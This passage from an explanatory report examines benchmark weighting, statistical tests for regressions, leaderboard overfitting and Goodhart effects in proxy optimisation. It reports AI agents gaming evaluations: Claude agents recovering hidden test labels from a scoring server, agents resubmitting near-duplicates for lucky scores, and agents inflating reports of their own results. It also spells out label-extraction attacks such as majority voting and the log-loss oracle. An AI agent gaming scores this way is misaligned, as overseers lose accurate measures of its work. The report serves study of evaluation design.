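which is largest when g = xv. If all the weights are equal, an item that is ten times as improvable as another therefore gets ten times the improvement. The lab also spends ten times as much on it, however little anyone values the result. An item outside the benchmark has a weight of zero and gets nothing.

Haupt and colleagues then work out which weight would be best for society as a whole:

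v* = w × x/(x + rs)

Here w is the item's welfare weight, or how much society values improvement on it, s is the variance in the item's score due to chance, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. The designer reduces the weight of a noisy item because effort on it exposes the lab to more risk. If there is no noise, the best weight is w.

Being easy to improve is therefore not enough reason to give an item less weight. If two items are equally valuable and equally noisy, the formula gives more weight to the one that is easier to improve. Equal weights do harm when the easier items are also less valuable. Suppose improving a spelling item is worth 1 and improving a legal item is worth 5, but the spelling item is ten times as improvable, with x = 1 for the legal item. If both weights are 1, the lab raises spelling by 10 and law by 1. If the weights equal the items' values and there is no noise,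 it still raises spelling by 10 but raises law by 5.

This simple version leaves out the competition between tasks in Holmström and Milgrom's model. An agent in an overnight loop does face that competition, because it has time for only a limited number of experiments. Each attempt at an easy item takes time the agent could have used on a harder one.

Haupt and colleagues estimated the three quantities for items in OLMES, a collection of public benchmarks. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve 50.3% of the items, reinforcement learning for 35.4%, and more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) for 14.3%. The median cost was 29 times higher for the pretraining items than for the fine-tuning items. If all items had equal weight, a lab would therefore concentrate on the fine-tuning items. Items from HellaSwag also had about three times the noise of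 items from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, even after an adjustment for difficulty.

Value is much harder to estimate. Haupt and colleagues used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with, and a language model to match benchmark items to kinds of work. By this measure, for every mathematics item there was a general-knowledge item that workers valued more. But the survey leaves out the interests of scientists, students and consumers, some of whom may value mathematics more.

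The cost estimates came from models with 4 billion parameters and the noise estimates from models with 410 million, both far smaller than leading models. Haupt and colleagues did not calculate a final set of weights or observe a lab responding to one. Their work explains how equal weights could misdirect effort, but we don't know how much they do in practice.

### When the average is the right target

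An average is the right target if the items are interchangeable. Karpathy did not care which passages of validation text his model predicted well, so a gain on one passage made up for an equal loss on another. Under that condition, 12 new passes and 8 new failures are as good as 4 new passes and no new failures, and rejecting the edit to protect the 8 items would give up a net gain of 4.

The case for the average weakens when breaking an item costs more than repairing one is worth. Let each new pass be worth 1 and each new failure cost k. The edit in the worked example is then worth 12 − 8k, which is positive only if k is less than 12/8 = 1.5. The same calculation gives very different limits for the model updates:

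| Update and benchmark | Change in accuracy | Largest k at which the update still breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | +0.17 points | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, MMLU-Pro | +2.1 points | about 1.17 |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, HellaSwag | +37.4 points | about 16 |

The first two updates are worthwhile only if a new failure is hardly worse than a missed improvement. The Phi update is worthwhile unless a new failure is vastly worse than a missed improvement. Using an acceptance gate that forbids all new failures amounts to counting a new failure as infinitely worse.

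There are good reasons to think k is often above 1. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that users learn what a model can do and must relearn it when the model changes. Users may also have learned to work around its mistakes, so even a different wrong answer can cause trouble. Yan and colleagues add that other software often depends on a model's output, and a new error can break that software.

The damage also depends on who uses the output. On Xu and Wu's instruction-following benchmark, the update from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered accuracy by 3.9 points under a strict check, but by only 0.04 points under a looser one that forgave minor formatting errors. A program that needs an exact format would fail more often after this update, while a person reading the answers might not notice a difference.

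### Telling damage from noise

Some flips are only noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice with the same command on 25,282 questions, and 1.3% of the verdicts changed. Moving the model to different hardware or software, which in theory should not affect its answers, changed up to 2.8%. These changes come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, which can lead a model to choose another word.

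The standard paired test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, helps to judge whether a change in the total is larger than noise would produce. It ignores items that pass both times or fail both times, because they give no information about which version is better. If the two versions are equally accurate overall, each remaining item is as likely to be a new pass as a new failure.

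The worked example has 20 such items, 12 new passes and 8 new failures. A fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about 25% of the time, so the 4-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. McNemar's original statistic, the squared difference between new passes and new failures divided by their sum, is also small here: (12 − 8)²/(12 + 8) = 0.8, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

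The other ways of gaining 4 points give different results:

| New passes | New failures | Chance of at least this many new passes if the versions are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6% |
| 12 | 8 | 25% |
| 30 | 26 | 34% |

The score is 74 in every row, but the evidence for a real gain is strongest when nothing has broken. Someone who has only the two totals cannot run this test.

Treating the two scores as independent would also waste information. In the worked example, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points because both versions were scored on the same test. It would be about 6.3 points if the scores came from two separate sets of 100 items.

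Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided version of the test to check whether compression had made a model worse. One method changed 8.7% of the verdicts and left accuracy almost unchanged. Another changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. The test correctly did not flag the first method. For the second, it gave a probability below 0.0001 that noise alone would produce a loss that large. A rule based on the number of changed verdicts would have treated the two methods almost identically.

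The harmless method also shows why McNemar's test does little to protect particular items. The method changed about 2,200 verdicts, of which roughly 1,100 must have been new failures. The test found no significant difference because a similar number of new passes balanced them. Its result would be the same whether those 1,100 failures were rounding noise or permanent damage to questions that somebody relied on.

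We have to run an item repeatedly to tell whether an edit has changed its pass rate. One pass before the edit and one failure after it aren't enough. If the item passes all three runs before and fails all three after, Fisher's exact test, which Xu and Wu used, still gives a 10% probability of so extreme a difference arising by chance. With five runs on each side, the probability falls to 0.8%, but testing hundreds of items would still produce some false alarms unless we correct for the number of tests.

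Xu and Wu checked how misleading single runs are by randomly drawing one of the 50 results for each item and model. Across their nine comparisons, the single runs contained 175 negative flips. Only 87 of these were on items that had become reliably worse, and 8 were on items that had become reliably better. The full 50 runs showed 202 reliably worse items, so the single runs missed more than half of them. Cacioli found a similar problem with the Llama models. Single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes they showed were not reliable.

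Repeated runs take a lot of compute when a loop tries many edits. Xu and Wu needed 135,000 responses to compare three models. An overnight loop that tested 100 edits on 900 items, running each item 50 times per edit, would need 4.5 million.

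## What can an agent learn from the score alone?

An agent that never sees the test items can still fit its work to them, because every score carries some information about them. The simplest way is to submit many attempts and keep whichever scores best. A more deliberate agent can combine scores to work out the hidden answers. Either way, the agent's score on the test items rises while its performance on new items stays the same.

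### The best of many lucky scores

Suppose 100 candidate programs are equally good, and each one's score is its true quality plus an independent random error. The highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. On a test of 1,000 items where every candidate has a true accuracy of 80%, one standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points.

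| Equally good candidates | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Score of the apparent winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 81.9% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 83.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 84.1% |

On a new test, the winner would score 80% on average. The effect is smaller if the candidates make mostly the same mistakes, because an easy set of items then raises all their scores.

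*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* calls this cost the overfitting tax. The tax depends on the total number of candidates scored, so splitting a search into more generations does not necessarily reduce it.

An agent can also get more chances at a high score without any new ideas. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes agents that resubmitted near-identical work in the hope of a lucky score. One agent decided that its hidden test was "noise-dominated" and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. A reader of the post reported that an agent with 20 submissions used the last 13 to try different random seeds for one algorithm. Its instructions had said that its true goal was to do well on a separate hidden test set, where there was no reason to expect those seeds to help.

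### Turning scores into answers

Keeping only the best guess wastes the information in all the other scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses an attack that uses them in machine learning contests like those on the website Kaggle. Contestants receive test items without the answers, submit their own answers, and see a score on a public leaderboard.

A slightly stronger version of the attack works like this on 1,000 yes-or-no items:

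1. Submit 100 lists of random answers and note each score. The scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.
2. Reverse every answer in any list that scored below 50%. A list that scored 48.7% becomes one that would score 51.3%.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the 100 lists.

After step 2, the lists are right 51.3% of the time on average. The correct answer to an item therefore gets about 51.3 votes out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. It wins the vote about 60% of the time, so the final list scores about 60%, compared with about 54% for the best single random list. On new items the method still scores 50%, because the lists contain no information about them.

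For k lists and n items, the expected accuracy is Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Four times as many lists would raise the score to about 69%. Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% with the original number of lists. They proved that its advantage over guessing grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). They also simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, of which only 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard, and the attacker did not need to know which 4,000.

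An agent can find the label of a particular item by changing its answer to that item and submitting again. With 1,000 items, the accuracy goes up or down by 0.1 percentage points, and the direction reveals the label. Feedback that says only "better" or "not better" is enough for this.

AI agents have discovered on their own how to recover hidden test labels from a score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine Claude agents worked on training a strong model with a weaker model's unreliable labels. The agents submitted predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. They picked the five test examples they were least sure of, tried both labels for each, and kept whichever scored higher. The researchers had removed the labels from the agents' working environment but had not foreseen that the agents would recover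 them this way.

### Finer scores reveal more

Accuracy weights every item equally, so one total rarely shows which answers were right. Some scores let a contestant weight each item differently. Log-loss, for example, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the contestant assigned to the correct answer.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, shows how to exploit this with two items that each belong to class A, B or C. The contestant gives the first item's classes probabilities of e⁻², e⁻¹ and the remainder, and the second item's classes e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder. Each combination of correct answers then produces a different loss:

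| | Second item is A | Second item is B | Second item is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First item is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First item is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

If the reported loss is 3.00, the first item must be A and the second must be B, so the agent can work out both labels from a single score.

Whitehill tried the method in a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening, which had 512 test images in three classes. Each submission tested up to six images. For images still to be tested, it gave the three classes equal probability, so their share of the loss was known in advance. Six images have 3⁶ = 729 possible labellings, and the losses differed enough to identify the correct one. Whitehill could not find probabilities that separated the losses well enough for seven images.

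Whitehill worked out all 512 labels from the scores of fewer than 100 submissions, reaching a perfect score and fourth place out of 848 without training a model. The final ranking used a larger test set. Whitehill could only guess evenly across the classes for the other 75% of the images, and fell to 225th.

Other scores reveal less, but an agent can still learn from them. AUC measures how reliably a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, so it depends on comparisons between items. Even so, *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) describes how a contestant whose classifier is already good can deduce a few labels with certainty from the score.

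### Limits on what the agent is told

The simplest defence is to limit the number of submissions. Kaggle allowed five a day in the cancer contest, which was enough for Whitehill to game the score. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed their agents' tricks only when it was as low as about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents used the same tricks but budgeted their submissions more carefully.

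Blum and Hardt proposed limiting what each submission reveals. Their method, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. Score the new submission privately.
2. If it beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

A contestant whose submission fails cannot tell whether it was slightly better than the record or much worse, so most of the random lists in the voting attack would reveal very little. With a margin of one point, the record can improve at most about 100 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions the contestant makes. Blum and Hardt proved that, after k submissions scored on n test examples, the leaderboard's error grows no faster than about (log(k)/n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that bound by about 1.3. On an ordinary leaderboard,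 the error that the voting attack can cause grows with √k, so the same increase in submissions can raise it up to tenfold.

Another version sets its own margin from how much the two submissions differ item by item. It held up well against the voting attack, but a contestant can still exploit its formula. On 1,000 items, correcting one answer gains 0.1 points, which only equals the margin and goes unreported. Correcting two gains 0.2 points against a margin of about 0.14, so the gain is reported and the contestant learns that both old answers were wrong. Someone who started with random answers and reversed them two at a time would find both wrong in a quarter of the pairs, and would reach about 75% after 500 submissions. A fixed margin of one point prevents this, because the contestant would have to correct more than ten answers at once for a gain to be reported.

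The Ladder is also weaker when a participant holds multiple accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a reusable holdout for analysts who have their own training data as well as a hidden set. The algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the two sets. If they roughly agree, the analyst receives only a one-bit confirmation. If they disagree, the analyst has overfitted the training data and receives an answer with random noise added, which keeps any single hidden item from having much influence on the answer. Thresholdout can handle a number of questions exponential in the size of the hidden set, provided the analyst does not overfit too often.

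A second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is the accuracy at least 80%?" Ten such answers can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories, so an agent that knows nothing else about the hidden items can end up with at most 1,024 programs. Suppose any program chosen in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a badly misleading score. Then the chance that at least one of the 1,024 gets such a score is at most about 0.1%. If the agent instead received ten exact accuracies on 1,000 items, there would be about 10³⁰ possible histories, and the same calculation would give no guarantee.

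Repeating a run with new seeds reduces a different error, the random variation from training. Averaging each candidate over four seeds halves this error, and so halves the part of the winner's excess that comes from it. But the experimenter, rather than the agent, has to choose the seeds. Wen and colleagues' agents tried many seeds, kept the best model, and used it to train the next model.

What an agent can learn from the score also depends on the form of its submission. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner required agents to submit a trained model. A separate program ran the model on hidden test examples, so the agents had no list of answers to change one at a time.

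### The cost to honest work

All these limits also withhold information from an agent that is trying to do good work. Suppose three edits would each raise accuracy by 0.4 points, for a total of 1.2. Under a Ladder with a one-point margin, an agent running a keep-if-better loop would test each edit separately, see no improvement, and discard all three. When Askarbekuly and colleagues stopped printing the correct verse numbers in their second Quran study, they removed answers that an agent could copy, but also details that a programmer would use to find a bug.

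Limiting feedback may hurt agents' performance less than this suggests. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran Claude agents on eight machine learning tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. Some agents received a full validation score for each model, and others learned only whether the model had beaten the previous best. The agents with this one-bit feedback did as well as those with full scores, or better.

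Besides seeing the score, these agents could study the training data and watch their models train. An agent with only the score would probably suffer more from losing its detail. The one-bit answers also came with a guaranteed limit on the gap between measured and true accuracy. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation items, the gap was at most 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, with 95% confidence that the limits held for all the models together.

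### Little overfitting on Kaggle

The attacks show how far a leaderboard can mislead, but most contestants do not attack it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test set and bases the final ranking on another, so a gap between the two scores is a sign of overfitting.

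Overfitting had little effect on scores in the contests. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between scores on the two parts of the test data was mostly within two points and about as likely to favour either part. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest of these contests, it was about one point at most. Five contests had larger gaps, but one had unevenly divided data and the others had very small test sets or data from only a few people. Statistical tests found more gaps than chance alone should produce, so some overfitting probably occurred.

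The largest of these contests had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 publicly scored items. If every submission had been a random list of yes-or-no answers, a vote combining them would have scored about 62% on the public items and 50% on the private ones. Real contestants were trying to predict the answers, and their public and private scores rose together.

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason for this. People who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Good models also tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance.

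Contestants who try to raise their leaderboard score can overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a particle physics contest that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

Automatic tuning is closer to what an agent does. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for cases where further tuning improved the validation score but produced a worse model than one found earlier. This happened in about 40% of tuning runs.

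### Agents that run hundreds of experiments

Bertran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that AI agents can also search without much overfitting. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of an earlier agent's best method, limited to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The fresh agent largely matched the earlier agent's performance without access to its code or the validation data. A description that short can hold little information about the quirks of thousands of validation items. In one language modelling run, even 16 tokens were enough, though 8 were too few.

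The same agents overfitted readily when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Of the 102 models recorded, 38 did over 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. This advantage disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short description. In the main experiments, the agents had been told to try a range of approaches and could query the validation set only through a controlled program.

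*AIRA_2* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle contests, choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap overstates the damage from overfitting, because choosing by test score also selects submissions that were lucky on the test. Part of the gap also came from agents that reported inflated scores for their own work.

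Wen and colleagues' agents had unlimited submissions, and their results on new tasks were mixed. The score ran from 0, for a strong model that did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, for one that did as well as if trained on correct labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.97 on the chat task the agents had optimised, 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Two human researchers' best score on the chat task was 0.23. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. A trial of one method on a much larger production model found no significant improvement. A method can work on one kind of data and fail on another, so the drop on code doesn't necessarily come from luck or leaked labels.

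Chen and colleagues had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem, and the researchers acknowledge that the best score is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". But for all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised against. The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once for each problem. When they optimised only one, the gains did not generalise.

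## When does further optimisation stop helping or do harm?

An agent that keeps raising a proxy score may go on improving the work, stop improving it, or start to damage it. The outcome depends on the error in the proxy. We can write the proxy as

M = G + ξ

where M is a candidate's proxy score, G is its true quality, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. A candidate is any version of the work that the agent might keep.

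A discrepancy that is the same for every candidate does no harm, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). An agent could therefore safely have optimised against the judge that rated every piece of code one point too high. A discrepancy that varies between candidates is a problem because the agent then selects for a high discrepancy as well as for high quality.

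### Normally distributed errors

Suppose the proxy score is the sum of true quality G and noise ξ, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional case. On average, half of a measured gain is luck, so a candidate that scores 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected quality 2 points above average. Further optimisation therefore keeps improving expected quality, but by only half as much as it raises the score.

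El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, looked at the correlation between M and G among only the candidates with the best proxy scores. With equal variances of 1, the figures are:

| Candidates kept | Average proxy score | Average quality | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.01% | 5.60 | 2.80 | 0.22 |

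The correlation falls because the finalists have nearly the same proxy score, so the score explains little of the difference in their quality. The proxy becomes a poor way to choose between them, even though they keep getting better. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this the benign case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

They also dropped the assumption that quality and error are independent. If G has variance a, ξ has variance b, and their covariance is c, the expected quality of candidates above a high threshold m is approximately

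m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With equal variances this is still m/2, whatever the covariance. The expression is negative only if a + c, the covariance between the proxy and quality, is negative. So if everything is normally distributed, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with quality never becomes harmful, however hard an agent optimises it.

### Rare but very large errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. In distributions with heavier tails, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly as the value grows.

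Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an agent keeps only candidates with a proxy score above some threshold m greater than 1. A perfect candidate needs an error of at least m − 1 to pass, and a worthless one needs an error of at least m. The average quality of the candidates that pass depends on how much more likely the smaller error is:

- With normal errors, the perfect candidate's advantage grows as the threshold rises, so average quality approaches 1.
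- With exponential errors, the advantage is the same at every threshold, so average quality levels off below 1.
- With power-law errors, the advantage shrinks to nothing, so average quality rises, peaks and then falls back to 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

Suppose the errors follow a power law, with a minimum error of 0.01 and a probability of (0.01/x)^2.5 that an error exceeds x. The correlation between proxy and quality across all candidates is 0.999, high enough that almost anyone who checked the proxy before using it would accept it.

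| Threshold | Share of candidates that pass | How many times likelier a perfect candidate is to pass than a worthless one | Average quality of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 60 | 100,000 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 5,000 | 401 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 in 230,000 | 5.7 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 1 in 36 million | 1.3 | 0.52 |

Further optimisation does harm only when selection is extreme. Running 100 experiments overnight would keep the result close to the peak, but searching through several hundred thousand candidates would lose most of the gain.

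El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more cautious rule of thumb. They warn that at a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and quality, keeping less than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%. These limits are far too strict for normally distributed errors, and sometimes for heavy-tailed ones. In one of their examples, where quality and error both followed power laws, stricter selection became harmful only at about 1 candidate in 4 million. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, it never becomes harmful, because the highest scores then come mostly from exceptional work.

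The two papers use the terms "weak" and "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak when the correlation among top candidates is near zero, and strong when it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify cases by what eventually happens to expected quality:

| Name | Expected quality as the agent pushes the proxy ever higher | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, although the correlation falls to zero | Normal quality and normal error, with quality varying more |
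| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Evenly spread quality, exponential error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | The worst candidates get the largest errors |

The power-law example counts as strong under the earlier definition but only weak under the later one, because quality falls back to the average but not below it.

### Errors that are largest for bad work

An agent can do much worse than average if the score's error depends on quality. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's models, quality cannot fall below zero and worse candidates tend to get larger errors. The expected quality of candidates scoring above a high threshold m is approximately (η/m)^(b − 1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold therefore divides expected quality by about 4 when b = 3 and by about 16 when b = 5. Light tails were safer when error and quality were independent,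 but here they make quality decline faster because a large error is stronger evidence that the candidate is bad.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case, in which expected quality falls without limit. The proxy's error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so checking those two statistics would not reveal the problem. Only the thickness of the error's tail differs, and it is thickest for the worst candidates.

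Gaming often makes a score's error depend on the true quality of the work. In ComtradeBench, invented trade records got nearly full marks, and the error was so large because the records were worthless. A model that assumes errors are independent of quality leaves out such cases.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users gradually came to prefer whatever it had already shown them. The proxy underestimated this effect, but its correlation with users' true satisfaction was still 0.8 across a wide range of algorithms. Of 100,000 algorithms, the one with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. The simulation is very simple, so it illustrates a danger but doesn't show how common it is.

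### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with several attributes that people value and that compete for a limited resource. The proxy counts only some of these attributes.

One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the agent shifts resources towards those two, all four attributes reach 5 and the total rises to 20, the best possible. The proxy is then only 10, so the agent keeps going. If no attribute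 can go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the other two. The proxy has risen to 14.1, but the total has fallen to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could take a little more from one of them and raise the proxy. They also proved that, under certain conditions, any algorithm that eventually maximises the proxy will push true value to or below any given level, however low. Besides the shared resource, this requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. It also requires compactness, which means that for any chosen level of value, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than that level. Diminishing returns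 are one reason compactness might hold.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Neth considers a world with two valuable features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. The total has fallen from 6 if they started with 3 of each, but risen from 4 if they started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not guarantee that optimisation leaves things worse than they were at the start. Compactness also rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

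Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature the proxy omits is now above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Given Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result, this condition implies that maximising the proxy eventually does harm. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it is practical to ask whether a particular proxy meets it. For example, a university department that rewards the number of papers can ask whether insignificant papers, however many, could be better than what it publishes now.

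Neth uses this argument to explain what is wrong with value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for what happens when simplified metrics replace richer values. The result concerns the long run, and a proxy may do a lot of good before then, so Neth does not conclude that people should avoid proxies.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies: stop the agent from changing the omitted attributes, or keep revising the proxy so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. The second remedy works if the agent wastes nothing and people revise the proxy often enough. Neth objects that both remedies require measuring things that people left out of the proxy because they could not measure them.

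### The cost of wrong weights

A proxy can include everything that matters and still give it the wrong weights. Suppose an agent divides a household's budget among several goods. The household's satisfaction is Σ c log f, where f is the share of the budget spent on a good and c is the good's importance. The importances add up to 1. The best plan spends in proportion to importance, so f = c for every good. An agent that works from mistaken importances ĉ will spend in proportion to those, and the household loses exactly

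Σ c log(c/ĉ)

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical. Because satisfaction is logarithmic, we can convert each loss L into an equivalent budget cut of 1 − e^(−L):

| True importance of two goods | Agent's estimate | Loss | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 60 : 40 | 0.02 | 2% |
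| 99 : 1 | 50 : 50 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 50 : 50 | 99 : 1 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 50 : 50 | 100 : 0 | Infinite | 100% |

Moderate mistakes do little damage. Wasting half the budget on an unimportant good does less damage than nearly forgetting an important one. Forgetting a good entirely causes an infinite loss, because the logarithm makes every good essential. If the household could do without the forgotten good, the loss would be finite.

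### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise a language model against it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far this optimisation can go before answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences.

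Gao and colleagues optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method had moved the distribution of answers from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward R, measured from its starting value, followed a simple curve for each method:

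- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold reward rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, so quadrupling the KL divergence from its value at the peak eliminates the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks.

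The gold reward would have kept rising if the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, so its decline shows that they were not. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same general pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging quality, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a rise and then a fall in quality, but not one exact formula.

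Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pD)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence, D is the number of comparisons in the data, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true rewards. Moving further from the starting point helps only until K reaches roughly log(pD). After that, the data contain too little information to support a larger gain. More data raises the limit very slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 40%.

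Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log D) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and one based on log D explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy. The advantage of √(log D) was clearer for the larger proxies. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model on the reward.

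Gao and Aouad both used a "gold" reward model in place of people, so their curves measure the gap between two models and leave out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

### Stopping early

If true quality rises and then falls, an agent can avoid the decline by stopping at the right time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the decline geometrically and uses that explanation to derive a stopping rule.

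Each possible way of behaving can be described by how often it leads to each action in each situation. These descriptions form a region with flat walls, and both the proxy and the true reward are linear functions over it. An agent that improves the proxy as fast as possible first moves straight through the interior, which also improves the true reward as long as the angle between the two is less than 90°. When the agent hits a wall, it has to turn and follow the wall, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

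Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two tasks, with x hours on the first and y on the second. The proxy is 2x + y, but the true reward is x + 2y. The agent spends two hours on the first task for each hour on the second until it has used all 10, at x = 6.7 and y = 3.3. The proxy is then 16.7 and the true reward is 13.3. From there, the agent can raise the proxy only by moving hours from the second task to the first. When all 10 hours are on the first task, the proxy has risen to 20 and the true reward has fallen to 10.

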